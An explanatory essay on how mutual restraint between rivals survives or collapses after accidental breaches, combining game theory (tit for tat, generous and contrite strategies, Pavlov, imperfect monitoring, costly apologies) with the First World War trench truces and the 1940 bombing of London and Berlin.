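# How mutual restraint survives or collapses after accidental violations

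## What is a mutual restraint regime, and what counts as an accidental violation?

A mutual restraint regime is an arrangement, written or unspoken, in which rivals each forgo an action on condition that the others forgo it too. Enemies have held back from using poison gas, bombing cities and firing nuclear weapons on these terms. AI developers face a similar problem when each would delay a dangerous system only if its competitors did. Accidents matter because conditional restraint depends on what each side believes the other is doing. A lost bomber crew can break a limit its own government meant to keep, and the people it bombs can't tell that it was a mistake.

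In the Korean War of 1950–53, both sides showed considerable restraint even though the fighting was very violent. The United States did not use nuclear weapons or bomb across the Yalu River into China. Its enemies did not bomb South Korea, attack American bases in Japan, or attack American ships at sea except from shore batteries. This restraint was largely tacit, meaning that it rested on observed behaviour and expectation, with no written agreement.

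Other regimes are formal. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed chemical weapons in war, and all the European powers that fought the Second World War had signed it. The economist Thomas Schelling nevertheless doubted that the signatures explain why gas was not used in that war. In passages from *Arms and Influence* reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), he argued that the Protocol only gave both sides terms they could keep if they chose to, "under pain of reciprocity". On this view, a treaty between enemies is enforced much like an unspoken deal, by the threat that the other side will stop complying. But a treaty can define terms and set out exceptions, whereas bargaining by example leaves, as Schelling put it, "little room for fine print".

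### The logic of reciprocity

Game theorists usually model the temptation to cheat with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Here cooperating means holding back and defecting means doing the forbidden thing. The conventional payoffs to one player are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player holds back** | 3 | 0 |
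| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

A player scores higher by defecting whatever the rival does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the rival defects. So two sensible players who meet once end up with 1 each, although both would prefer 3 each. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), writes the ranking as T > R > P > S, for the temptation to defect (5), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1) and the sucker's payoff (0). He adds a second condition, R > (T + S)/2, which means that steady restraint must give each player a higher average score than taking turns exploiting each other. With these numbers, the averages are 3 and 2.5.

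Repetition changes the answer because players can base each move on earlier ones. The simplest way to do this is tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer tournaments that Axelrod ran, and it won both, the second in a field of 63. Tit for tat can't outscore its opponent in any single match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won the tournaments by getting a wide range of other strategies to cooperate.

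Cheating against tit for tat stops being worthwhile when another round is likely enough. Let *w* be the probability that each round is followed by another. Always cooperating yields 3/(1 − *w*) on average. Always defecting yields 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), which is no better than cooperating once *w* reaches one half. Alternating between defecting and cooperating, with the punishment falling in the cooperative rounds, yields 5/(1 − *w*²), and always cooperating matches this only when *w* is at least two thirds. Rivals who expect to keep meeting can therefore sustain restraint without trusting or liking each other.

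All of this assumes that each side acts as it intended and correctly sees what the other did. Real rivals face noise, meaning that either side may carry out a cooperative move wrongly or misread one as hostile. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares ways of adapting reciprocity to noise.

### Why a small crossing can look like a large one

In the game, both players know what counts as defecting. Rivals who cannot negotiate have to work that out from the situation, and *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) examines how they do this. Schelling asked people, in what he called an unscientific sample, where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York City with no prior arrangement. A majority picked Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. Each had looked for the answer that the stranger would expect them to expect.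 Schelling called such an answer a focal point.

Limits in war work the same way, he argued. They have to differ in kind from the alternatives, because a difference of degree gives the two sides no obvious point at which to expect each other to stop. A rule of "no gas" is clear, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. National borders, rivers and the line between nuclear and conventional weapons are also clear limits, and one could add a rule against attacking capitals. The amount of destruction can matter less than the difference in kind. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study, notes that the first firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 did far more damage than the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, yet American and Japanese leaders both saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war.

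The simplicity that makes such a line easy to find also makes it brittle. Schelling gives the example of a negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent. If he falls back to 50, he can hold there, but if he falls back to 49, the other side will assume he will keep conceding. "No gas" is like the 50 per cent position because after the first gas shell there is no obvious second rule to retreat to. Schelling warned that once belligerents break the old rules, they may not find new ones in time to stop the war from widening. This is why a case like the bombs that fell on London by mistake in 1940 is worrying regardless of how much they destroyed.

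A regime can survive a single crossing. *Dangerous Thresholds* points out that thresholds exist in the minds of the people involved, so the injured side has some freedom to decide that a stray shell was not a real crossing. A conspicuous line is also easy to go back to, since everyone can see whether the offender has stopped. For Schelling, one aim of a reprisal was to make the side that broke the rule observe it again.

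### Four kinds of accident, and one fake

An accidental violation is a breach of the limit that the responsible leadership did not intend. There are several ways to commit one, and the political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, mentions incidents that fit each:

- Operational error, where people carry out a permitted task badly. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 an American U-2 spy plane on a routine flight strayed over the Soviet Union.
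- Malfunction, where equipment does something nobody ordered. In 1890 a rifle went off by accident while US soldiers were searching a Sioux village at Wounded Knee, and a storm of gunfire followed.
- Unauthorised action by subordinates. In September 1939 a German submarine sank the British passenger liner *Athenia*, although its captain had strict orders to respect the rules protecting such ships.
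- A lawful act that the other side misreads as a breach. In the legend of King Arthur's last battle, at Camlan, a soldier at a tense parley drew his sword to kill a snake, and both armies thought the fighting had begun.

These categories can overlap. One of the helicopters in the failed American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980 had to land because a crew member had left a flak jacket or duffel bag over an engine cooling unit, which was both a malfunction and an error. Misreading differs from the other categories because leaders may have ordered exactly what happened and misjudged only how the other side would see it. In 1995 NATO planners in Bosnia sent cruise missiles against an air-defence target for purely practical reasons. According to *Dangerous Thresholds*, Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this first use of the missiles as a major escalation.

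A disguised violation is a deliberate breach passed off as an accident. From outside, it can look identical to a real accident, with the same aircraft crossing the same border and the same apology afterwards. The two differ in what the leadership intended, which the other side can't observe directly. The government on the receiving end can be deceptive too. If it already wants to escalate, it may treat an honest mistake as an attack and use it as a pretext.

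People tend to conflate two questions that Legro separates: why accidents happen, and why only some of them lead to a general breakdown of limits. The usual explanation for accidents is what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called friction. War is complicated, information is poor, and soldiers are frightened and tired, so some things will go wrong however good the plan. But friction explains little about what happens after an accident. The shot at Wounded Knee and the U-2's detour were both small mishaps, yet the shot set off a slaughter, while the detour added to the tension of a crisis that ended without war. At Wounded Knee, both sides were already gripping their rifles, each afraid that the other would shoot first. Legro puts more weight on organisational culture, meaning a military's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. He thinks it shapes both the accidents a service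 has and its readiness to forgive an enemy's.

Some remedies make accidental violations less likely, while others influence the response to them. Coded locks on nuclear weapons reduce the chance of an accidental launch. A hotline between capitals might affect what the other side does in the hour after such a launch, but it does nothing to prevent one.

### Live and let live in the trenches

Soldiers on the Western Front of the First World War built a regime of tacit restraint against their generals' wishes. In *Trench Warfare 1914–1918*, the sociologist Tony Ashworth (1980) reconstructed this "live and let live" system from diaries, letters and memoirs. His sources covered nearly all of the 57 British divisions, with an average of more than three sources for each. Axelrod then reinterpreted Ashworth's evidence as a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

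The players in his version are battalions of about a thousand men, facing each other across one to four hundred yards of no man's land. Each can shoot to kill or shoot to miss. Shooting to kill brings a short-run advantage, because a weakened enemy is less dangerous if headquarters orders a major battle in the sector. Both battalions still prefer mutual restraint to mutual slaughter, in which each loses men for little relative gain. Because the same units stayed opposite each other for long periods, each could make its restraint conditional on the other's. The generals had different incentives. The Allied command in particular believed that equal losses favoured its side, because Germany would run out of men first.

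The truces seem to have started with meals. By November 1914 ration parties on both sides were coming up after dark, and those hours went quiet. Rain caused other pauses, some of which continued after it stopped. In one sector soldiers reserved eight to nine in the morning for "private business", and flags marked spots that snipers left alone. Commanders could easily suppress truces that the men arranged by talking. Jones's *Understanding the 1914 Christmas Truce* quotes a British II Corps memorandum of 5 December 1914 that prohibited "unofficial armistices". Many soldiers ignored it at Christmas, and the corps commander, General Sir Horace Smith-Dorrien, was furious when he found out, according to The Gazette's *World War 1*. Courts martial followed in several cases, and spoken truces became rare.

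Unspoken restraint lasted longer, and it centered on conspicuous times and places, such as mealtimes and supply roads, as Schelling would have predicted. Either side could have shelled the wagons bringing up the other's food, but neither did because, as one British soldier explained, the enemy would respond in kind. The men also took care to show that they were not holding back out of weakness. German snipers, for example, would fire at one spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. In many sectors the artillery satisfied headquarters by shelling at such regular times that the other side knew when to keep clear.

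When one side went too far, the other often fired back two or three shots for each one, which is harsher than tit for tat. In theory, that should have led to endless escalation. Axelrod suggests that the exchanges usually died down because many shots missed and the side that had started the trouble could decline to escalate again. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about*, considers this awkward for the standard account because attacks and reprisals that kept occurring but stayed under control don't look much like two players of tit for tat in equilibrium. Seiyama seems right that the label fits poorly. The pattern also makes the trenches more relevant to accidents, since the system evidently coped with a fair number of breaches.

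Artillery fire regularly caused accidental violations. Gunners were less exposed to reprisals than the infantry and had less reason to keep the peace, so infantrymen made an effort to befriend the artillery's forward observers. One British officer opposite a Saxon unit heard shouting and went out to find men of both armies standing on their parapets. A German salvo then landed, and although it hurt nobody, everyone dived for cover and the British began swearing. A German climbed back onto his parapet and shouted that they were very sorry and hoped no one was hurt. He added, "It is not our fault, it is that damned Prussian artillery."

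For the two infantry units this was an accidental violation, whatever the gunners had intended. The Saxon distanced his own unit from the act, and his words were harder to dismiss because he stood up in front of armed and angry men to say them. Axelrod sees moral regret in the apology as well as an effort to avoid retaliation, and argues that long cooperation had led the two sides to care about each other's welfare. He doesn't say what happened next, so we don't know from his account whether the apology prevented a reprisal.

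The statistician Andrew Gelman raises a more basic objection to Axelrod's reading. His *Methodology as ideology* argues that the soldiers were generally not in a prisoner's dilemma, because holding fire immediately lowered their own risk. In a post for Good Authority, he notes that the political scientist Joanne Gowa had made the same point in a 1986 review of Axelrod's book. The dispute is over whether a soldier gained anything by shooting to kill on a quiet day. The benefit Axelrod relies on comes only if a big battle reaches that sector, while the danger of provoking the men opposite is immediate, so Gelman's version looks plausible for much of the line. If he is right, the truces are weaker evidence that reciprocity can hold back rivals who are strongly tempted to cheat. Restraint that benefits each side immediately should also survive accidents more easily, because neither side needs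 the threat of punishment to keep it going.

In Axelrod's account, raids brought the system down, not stray salvos, though stray salvos may well have ended local truces without anyone recording it. Headquarters had never been able to check whether men were shooting to kill. One unit kept a coil of German wire and sent in a piece whenever a senior officer wanted proof of a patrol. A raid on the enemy's trenches, by anything from ten to two hundred men, was much harder to fake because it produced either prisoners or casualties. Afterward, the attackers expected revenge but didn't know when or where it would come, and their victims didn't know whether more attacks would follow. Headquarters could also order counter-raids and set their size, so retaliation no longer died down as it had before. Men who had once aimed to miss now felt obliged to avenge dead friends.

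Axelrod says the British command's first aim in adopting raiding was to show the French that Britain was doing its share. The generals disliked the truces, but the command did not adopt raiding to end them.

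## Why can one mistake unravel cooperation that both sides want?

Tit for tat deters defection by copying a rival's last move, but it also copies defections made by accident. Suppose A and B both use the strategy and have cooperated for a long time, until A defects by accident. In the next round, B copies that defection, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In the round after that, A copies B's defection and B copies A's cooperation. They continue to alternate, each defecting only because the other has just done so. Each scores 5 and 0 in turn, an average of 2.5 per round instead of the 3 they earned when both cooperated.

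Another accident can end this pattern, either by restoring cooperation or by making things worse. If the player due to retaliate cooperates by mistake, full cooperation returns. If the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both keep defecting and earn 1 point each per round.

Axelrod called this alternating retaliation an echo effect. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, 2002) repeats an example from Wu and Axelrod in which a South Korean airliner flew over the Soviet Union by mistake and Soviet forces shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard. Cold War tension then rose sharply, but the echo soon faded, so the governments were evidently not playing strict tit for tat.

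Two players who both use tit for tat will eventually cooperate only half the time, however rarely they make mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that a player does the opposite of what it meant to do. A's move in any round copies B's previous move, which copied A's move before that, and so on back to the start, and each copy has probability *e* of being reversed. The probability that a player cooperates in round *n* is therefore ½ + ½(1 − 2*e*)ⁿ, which falls towards ½ as *n* grows. With an error rate of 1 per cent, cooperation falls to 75 per cent by round 34 and 57 per cent by round 100. A lower error rate only slows the decline. In the long run all four combinations of moves are equally common, as if both players were tossing coins, and *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the average payoff as (R + S + T + P)/4, which is 2.25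 with the usual numbers.

A single error does more damage when players take turns than when they move simultaneously. In *Optimality Under Noise*, Neill (2001) examines a version of the game with alternating moves. If A defects by accident, B defects in reply, A defects in reply to that, and the pattern continues, so the players go straight to mutual punishment. Military incidents look more like this version, since governments usually react to what has just happened.

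Harsher punishment doesn't help. Under a grim trigger, both players cooperate until the first defection and then defect for ever. This strongly deters deliberate cheating, and in a world without errors it would do no harm because nobody would ever have to carry out the threat. But if players make errors, one of them will eventually trigger the punishment by mistake. If each player errs with probability *e* per round, both get through a round without a mistake with probability (1 − *e*)², so cooperation lasts 1/[1 − (1 − *e*)²] rounds on average, or roughly 1/(2*e*). At a 1 per cent error rate that is about 50 rounds, and the chance of getting through 50 rounds without a breach is about 37 per cent. With ten parties erring at the same rate, the first breach would come after about ten rounds on average.

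### Generosity, contrition and Pavlov

Wu and Axelrod compared three ways of coping with noise: adding generosity to a reciprocal strategy, adding contrition to it, or switching to a different strategy, Pavlov. The table shows what happens after A defects by mistake when both players use the same rule. C means cooperate, D means defect, and A's move is listed first. The table omits generous tit for tat because its course depends on chance.

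| Rule used by both | Error | 1 round later | 2 rounds later | 3 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D |
| **Grim trigger** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **Contrite tit for tat** | D, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| **Pavlov** | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C |

A player using generous tit for tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, but leaves some apparent violations unpunished by answering defection with cooperation a fraction *q* of the time. The player has to choose at random which defections to forgive, because a rival who knew in advance could commit exactly those.

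Too much forgiveness invites cheating. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) gives a limit that Molander derived, which is equivalent to

*q* = min[1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)].

The two terms are limits on *q* that deter different kinds of cheating. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperating gains T − R, or 2 points, but loses R − S, or 3 points, if the other side retaliates. The other side retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, so a single defection brings no net gain on average if 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, which requires *q* to be no more than one third. A player who defects in every round gets 5 points when the other side forgives and 1 when it doesn't. That averages less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation if *q* is below one half. Because *q* must meet both limits, a player with these payoffs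 can forgive up to one defection in three.

Even this much forgiveness almost solves the problem. An accident between two such players leads to an average of two retaliatory defections before one of them forgives the other. With a 1 per cent error rate, they cooperate about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under strict tit for tat.

How much a player can safely forgive depends heavily on the temptation to cheat. Boerlijst and colleagues ran simulations with temptation payoffs of 3.5 and 5.5, leaving the other payoffs unchanged. The formula gives a limit of four fifths for the lower temptation and one sixth for the higher. The limit falls to zero as the gain from one successful defection approaches the loss from one act of retaliation. Rivals can therefore forgive stray shells more safely than a breach that might decide the whole contest.

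Generosity also makes it easier for a dishonest rival to cheat and call it an accident. At the limit of one third, a rival who occasionally defects on purpose loses nothing on average. Players also may not stay near the limit. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) simulated populations whose members tend to copy better-performing strategies and sometimes try new ones. Cooperation usually broke down because reciprocators had drifted into being too lenient. This makes sense because, while nearly everyone cooperates, a player who would never punish does about as well as one who would. Large populations with a mix of strategies resisted the drift better than small ones. It's unclear how far these results apply to governments, but a long quiet period could plausibly make them less ready to respond too.

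Contrition makes the side that erred responsible for restoring cooperation. Under contrite tit for tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, each player has a good or bad standing. A player loses its good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. The strategy is to defect only when one is in good standing and the other player is not, and a player who does this keeps its good standing. If player A defects by accident, it cooperates in the next round while player B retaliates. Both are then in good standing, so A doesn't hit back and cooperation resumes.

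Cheats gain much less from this remedy. The offender gets 5 points and then 0, one less than the 6 it would have earned by cooperating twice. It loses that point whether or not the breach was an accident, so B doesn't need to guess A's motives. Boerlijst and colleagues started 100 simulated populations from universal defection, with the higher temptation payoff and a small rate of mistaken moves. Contrite tit for tat or closely related strategies took over in 79 of them.

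The rule works only if both sides agree on who erred. Suppose A wrongly believes B has defected and retaliates, thinking this justified. B, who did nothing, sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates too, which A takes for a fresh offence. Each side is following the rule based on what it believes happened, but they end up trading blows just as they would under tit for tat. The same thing happens if a government doesn't know that its own forces have strayed. An arbitrator could settle who erred if both sides accepted the ruling.

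A player using Pavlov cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise, regardless of who was to blame. If both players use it, they both defect once after a mistake and then both cooperate. Boerlijst and colleagues show that Pavlov also restores cooperation when one player has misread the other's move, because neither has to know what really happened.

Pavlov's drawback is weak deterrence. The offender gets 5 points and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation, so cheating loses nothing at the usual payoffs and becomes profitable if the temptation payoff is any higher. A player who always defects against Pavlov averages 3 points a round, as much as an honest partner gets. Pavlov also depends on simultaneous moves. Neill shows that when players take turns, an error sends two Pavlov players into a repeating six-turn cycle of defections. Wu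 and Axelrod concluded that Pavlov was not robust. Pavlov would also be a strange policy for a government, which would have to treat an exchange of attacks as the signal to resume trusting the enemy.

### Tournaments with mistakes

In 1991 Bendor, Kramer and Stout published a computer tournament like Axelrod's, except that noise interfered with the players' view of each other. Tit for tat did rather poorly. The strategies that did well were generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did.

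In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recovered the original code for the 63 entries and ran the contest 25,000 times. Without noise, tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. When each move had a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, tit for tat lost its lead and average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent. The new winner cooperated 61 per cent of the time, slightly less than the average player, while tit for tat cooperated 70 per cent of the time.

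One reason may be that the entrants wrote their programs for a game without mistakes. Knight and colleagues point out that many would probably have built in some forgiveness if the rules had included noise. Still, the result seems to conflict with Wu and Axelrod's finding that generous tit for tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to noise. Both findings can be right, because the noisy rerun of the 63 entries did not include a generous tit for tat designed for noise. Gevers reports in *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments* that Wu and Axelrod's version forgave only 10 per cent of defections, well below the one third that the formula permits. Wu and Axelrod also found that contrition was more effective than generosity against players who had adapted to noise, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation.

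Another approach is to wait before deciding what a surprising move means. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional*, describe a program they entered in a 2005 competition with 165 entries and a 10 per cent error rate. It learned the other player's habits during the game. When a move broke those habits, the program carried on as before for a few rounds and revised its model of the other player only if the change persisted. The best version came third, behind two programs that were each helped by a team of other entries designed to give them points.

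The Saxon soldier who apologised for the Prussian artillery inspired the program. Au and Nau think the apology was convincing because it fitted how the Saxons had behaved until then. A record of restraint gives the other side a reason to read a breach as an accident. But a player who waits is also slow to notice a real change of policy, which meant losing a few points in the tournament.

### Slow to anger

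Human players are more patient than tit for tat. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, recruited 384 people at Harvard to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. A player who cooperated paid a sum to give the partner 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4 times as much, depending on the session. Each game had a 7 in 8 chance of continuing after every round. In the main sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight at random. It told players when it had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed their partner's.

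Cooperation depended on the size of that benefit. At the lowest ratio, always defecting was the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. Players cooperated in 32 per cent of moves at that ratio, compared with 49 to 61 per cent at the higher ones. Forgiving strategies can't save a regime whose members gain too little from it.

At the higher ratios, players cooperated 63 to 67 per cent of the time straight after a partner's first defection. Once they had started punishing a partner, they returned to cooperation in only 18 to 33 per cent of rounds. Most of the common cooperative strategies retaliated only after two or three defections, and many players said afterwards that they had attributed the first one to error. Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign that anyone used Pavlov, even where it would have been an equilibrium.

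The experimenters also varied the error rate when the benefit of cooperating was highest. People cooperated in 78 per cent of moves with no errors, 82 per cent with one error in sixteen moves and 59 per cent with one in eight. The rise from 78 to 82 per cent isn't statistically significant, so the lower error rate apparently didn't reduce cooperation. Players seem to have compensated by being more lenient, since they let a first defection pass 77 per cent of the time at that error rate and only 42 per cent of the time with no errors.

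When the benefit of cooperating was highest, the best strategy that people used was to retaliate only after two defections in a row. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated that it earned almost 30 points per game against the strategies people actually played, while always defecting earned about 21. A player could have earned about 0.2 per cent more by defecting in the opening round and then following the same patient rule, though nobody seems to have tried this. When the benefit was twice the cost, however, the best exploitative strategy beat the best cooperative one by about 5 per cent. Governments have far more reason to look for such chances to exploit a partner than students in a 90-minute session do.

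Van Lange and colleagues tested a smaller degree of generosity. Participants decided how many coins to give a partner, who was really a computer program. One version of the program returned exactly what it had received, while the other added one coin. When random errors made some gifts smaller than intended, people paired with the first version became less cooperative, but the extra coin in the second was enough to overcome this effect. The military equivalent would be a reprisal slightly weaker than the provocation, though soldiers in the trenches often made theirs stronger.

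The experiments are encouraging, but the errors in them did little harm. A student who loses a few cents to a partner's first defection can easily wait for a second defection before retaliating. A government can also wait after a border crossing or a small raid, but it has much less room to do so after a nuclear explosion or any breach that would leave it unable to respond later.

### Punishing a rival who did not cheat

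Often a side can't observe its rival's move. It sees only a signal that depends partly on what the rival did and partly on chance, which economists call imperfect monitoring. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) gives the classic model, in which several firms form a cartel and limit their output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. If the price drops, another firm may be secretly selling more than agreed, or customers may be buying less.

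The firms deal with this by choosing a trigger price. When the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then restore the cartel. If they have set the trigger and the length of the price war correctly, cheating is unprofitable, so no firm cheats and every price war starts because of weak demand.

The firms can work out that nobody cheated, but they still have to punish low prices with a price war. If they overlooked low prices whenever they believed nobody had cheated, each firm could safely start cheating.

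A made-up example shows how large the losses can be. Suppose two sides play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, and an alarm visible to both goes off in 10 per cent of rounds when both comply and in 50 per cent when one cheats. After an alarm, both defect for a fixed number of rounds. Cheating gains 2 points immediately but raises the chance of punishment by 40 percentage points, so punishment must take away at least 5 points to deter it. If players weigh near and distant rounds equally, they lose about 4.6 points relative to the long-run average in three rounds of punishment and about 5.7 in four, so four rounds are needed. The two sides then spend an average of 4 rounds in every 14 punishing each other, although neither has ever cheated.

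Better monitoring would prevent most of that loss. If the false alarm rate fell from 10 to 1 per cent, three rounds of punishment would be enough, and the sides would spend only about 3 per cent of their time in punishment. In the model, everyone sees the same price, so they all know when a punishment has begun and when it is due to end. States often lack such a shared signal, and one side's agreed punishment can then look to the other like a new attack.

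Robert Porter looked for this pattern in the records of the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railways that controlled eastbound freight from Chicago, mainly grain, in the 1880s. Such agreements were still legal, so the cartel operated openly and kept weekly figures. Porter found that prices switched several times between a high cooperative level and a much lower competitive one, and that changes in demand alone could not account for the switches. The cartel recovered from its price wars, as the theory predicts when punishments are temporary, whereas under a grim trigger the first war would have ended cooperation permanently. It is harder to tell whether the wars began without any cheating, because a secret discount that left no trace in the records could also have started one.

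### What an apology has to cost

In most of these models, players communicate only through their moves. The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues have studied evolutionary models in which players can also make an agreement beforehand and apologise for breaking it. A player can propose a commitment to cooperate, and the other can accept or refuse. If someone then defects, the offender may pay the victim a set amount as an apology, and the agreement continues. Without an apology, the agreement ends and the players fall back on whatever strategy they have for that case, which may be revenge.

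Without the option to apologize, players tended to take revenge after an agreement failed. Apology could keep agreements going even when mistakes were frequent, but only if it cost enough. Apologies that cost too little benefited players who defected on purpose and paid for an apology each time. The models also predict that apologies will cost more between players who have made a prior commitment, because the higher cost helps expose those who never meant to keep the agreement.

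As a rough guide, a single deliberate defection gains 2 points under the usual payoffs, so an apology that brings immediate forgiveness must take more than 2 points from the offender. Contrite tit for tat already takes 3 by making the offender cooperate while the other side retaliates. An explicit payment could have the same effect without a second defection, which matters a great deal if defecting means bombing a city. *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (2018) considers another source of credibility, using a model in which guilt can evolve because it makes apologies easier to trust.

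The offender still has to know that it erred before it can apologize. If the other side has misread an innocent act, the accused must either make amends for something it didn't do or let the agreement end.

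## Did bombs dropped on London by mistake end restraint on city bombing in 1940?

It's far from clear how much the mistaken bombing of London changed. Popular accounts of 1940 tell a story very like the echo effect in tit for tat. World History Encyclopedia's *London Blitz*, for example, says that a few German bombers struck London by mistake on 24 August, that Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and that the bombing of civilians then escalated for the rest of the war. The dates are right, but British bombers had been attacking targets in German towns since May, and German staff officers had been writing about terror raids on British cities since June.

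### From the 1939 understanding to the Blitz

Britain and Germany signed no treaty on bombing, but when war broke out in September 1939 they reached an understanding that neither would bomb undefended cities or civilians. Legro finds that it kept its authority for about nine months. Germany had made clear that its restraint depended on Britain's. The understanding left plenty of room for argument, because people directly engaged in the war effort generally counted as legitimate targets, and factories, docks and railway yards tend to stand among houses.

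On 11–12 May 1940, the second night of the German invasion of France and the Low Countries, British bombers attacked the west German town of Mönchengladbach. Legro thinks this may have been an accident. The Royal Air Force (RAF) returned there on 14–15 May and also bombed Aachen, while the War Cabinet was still debating whether to allow such raids. The historian H. W. Koch has suggested that Bomber Command was acting on its own authority, which would make the first breach unauthorised. Legro considers the evidence inconclusive and points out that ministers showed little irritation when they heard about the second raid.

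The War Cabinet gave its official approval on 15 May, the day after German bombers had devastated the centre of Rotterdam. British ministers took that attack for the start of unrestricted air war. According to Sallagar (1969), in *The Road to Total War*, however, the Dutch were negotiating a surrender when the bombers arrived, and the German general besieging the city fired flares to turn them back, but at least half the crews missed or ignored them. First reports put the dead at 30,000, but a later investigation found 980. The ministers' misunderstanding probably brought their decision forward by only a day or two. Wang (2026), in *Understanding Optimism*, shows from War Cabinet papers that they had provisionally agreed on 13 May to bomb the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, and had then put it off for three or four days, partly for fear of reprisals.

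Germany did not retaliate. Hermann Göring, who commanded the German air force (the Luftwaffe), wanted to, but Hitler reportedly brushed him off. Hitler said that somebody in Britain had probably panicked over the disaster in France, or else the RAF had acted without the Cabinet's permission. The story is second-hand, from a German general who told it to the writer Walter Ansel. If Hitler really believed this, he was excusing a deliberate policy as a lapse, because after 15 May the raids had the Cabinet's approval. He also had reasons to be lenient, since he expected Britain to make peace and wanted to turn on Russia. Legro adds that the Luftwaffe saw its main job as supporting the army.

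By August little restraint remained. The Luftwaffe was attacking British ports, airfields and aircraft factories, and its bombs killed 258 civilians in July and 1,075 in August. But Hitler had forbidden raids on London without his express permission. On the night of 24 August about a dozen German bombers set out for aircraft factories at Rochester and oil tanks at Thameshaven, some twenty miles east of London, but bombed London instead. The bombs started fires in the City, destroyed homes in several other districts and, according to Legro, killed four people. Sallagar mentions a rumour that British interference with German radio beams had led the crews astray.

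Churchill telephoned the head of the RAF, Sir Cyril Newall, and told him to hit Berlin now that the Germans had "begun to molest the capital". British bombers flew to Berlin on the night of 25 August and found it under thick cloud. They destroyed a wooden summer house in a suburb and injured two people. A second raid on 28 August killed ten, and two more raids followed on 30 and 31 August. Hitler returned to Berlin on the 29th and gave permission to attack London on the 30th. In a speech on 4 September he threatened to erase British cities. Three days later, according to Sarkar's *Saturday, 7 September 1940*, 348 bombers and 617 fighters crossed the Channel towards the London docks. More bombers came after dark. This began the Blitz, which lasted until May 1941.

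Historians give different sizes for the first Berlin raid, mostly because they count different things. Legro's figure of about 100 bombers is close to the 103 that Bomber Command sent to all its targets that night. Wang gives 67, which excludes the 36 that went elsewhere, and HistoryNet's 70 looks like the same number rounded. But Wang also notes that, according to Bomber Command's records, about half of the 103 were sent to Berlin. Churchill's private secretary, John Colville, wrote 89 in his diary the next day, which matches neither the total nor the number sent to Berlin and may come from an early report. Probably between 50 and 67 bombers set out for Berlin, and fewer found it.

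### The accident as the start of a spiral

On the simplest reading, each raid caused the next. According to the RAF Museum's *The Battle of Britain Phase Four*, the RAF bombed Berlin in retaliation for the mistaken bombing of London, and Hitler ordered an all-out attack on the city in revenge.

The evidence that the bombs on London led Britain to bomb Berlin is good. Bomber Command attacked Berlin the following night, even though it would have preferred an easier target and Berlin was so far away that British bombers could do little damage there. Sallagar argues that British leaders must have taken the London raid for a deliberate attack. They were expecting an invasion at any moment, and the Luftwaffe had already bombed other port cities.

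The provocation was also less isolated than the story implies. Wang lists German bombs on the suburbs of Croydon and Wimbledon on 18 August, on London proper on 22 August, and on several London districts on 25 and 28 August. Airminded's *Friday, 30 August 1940*, which follows the newspapers of the time, describes their concern about the capital's "night ordeals" and their reports of many incendiary bombs on the 28th. Sallagar is therefore wrong to say that the Germans did not follow up the first bombing of London for two weeks. By the end of August the British were responding to several nights of bombing, and the bombing on some of those nights may also have been accidental.

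Britain did little to make clear that its raid on Berlin was a reprisal. A reprisal can restore a broken rule only if the other side understands its purpose and expects it to stop. Airminded's *Tuesday, 27 August 1940* (2010) records that the air correspondent of *The Times* told readers not to imagine for a moment that the raid was a "tit-for-tat" reprisal. More raids on Berlin followed within the week, and German leaders had little reason to conclude that sparing London would end them.

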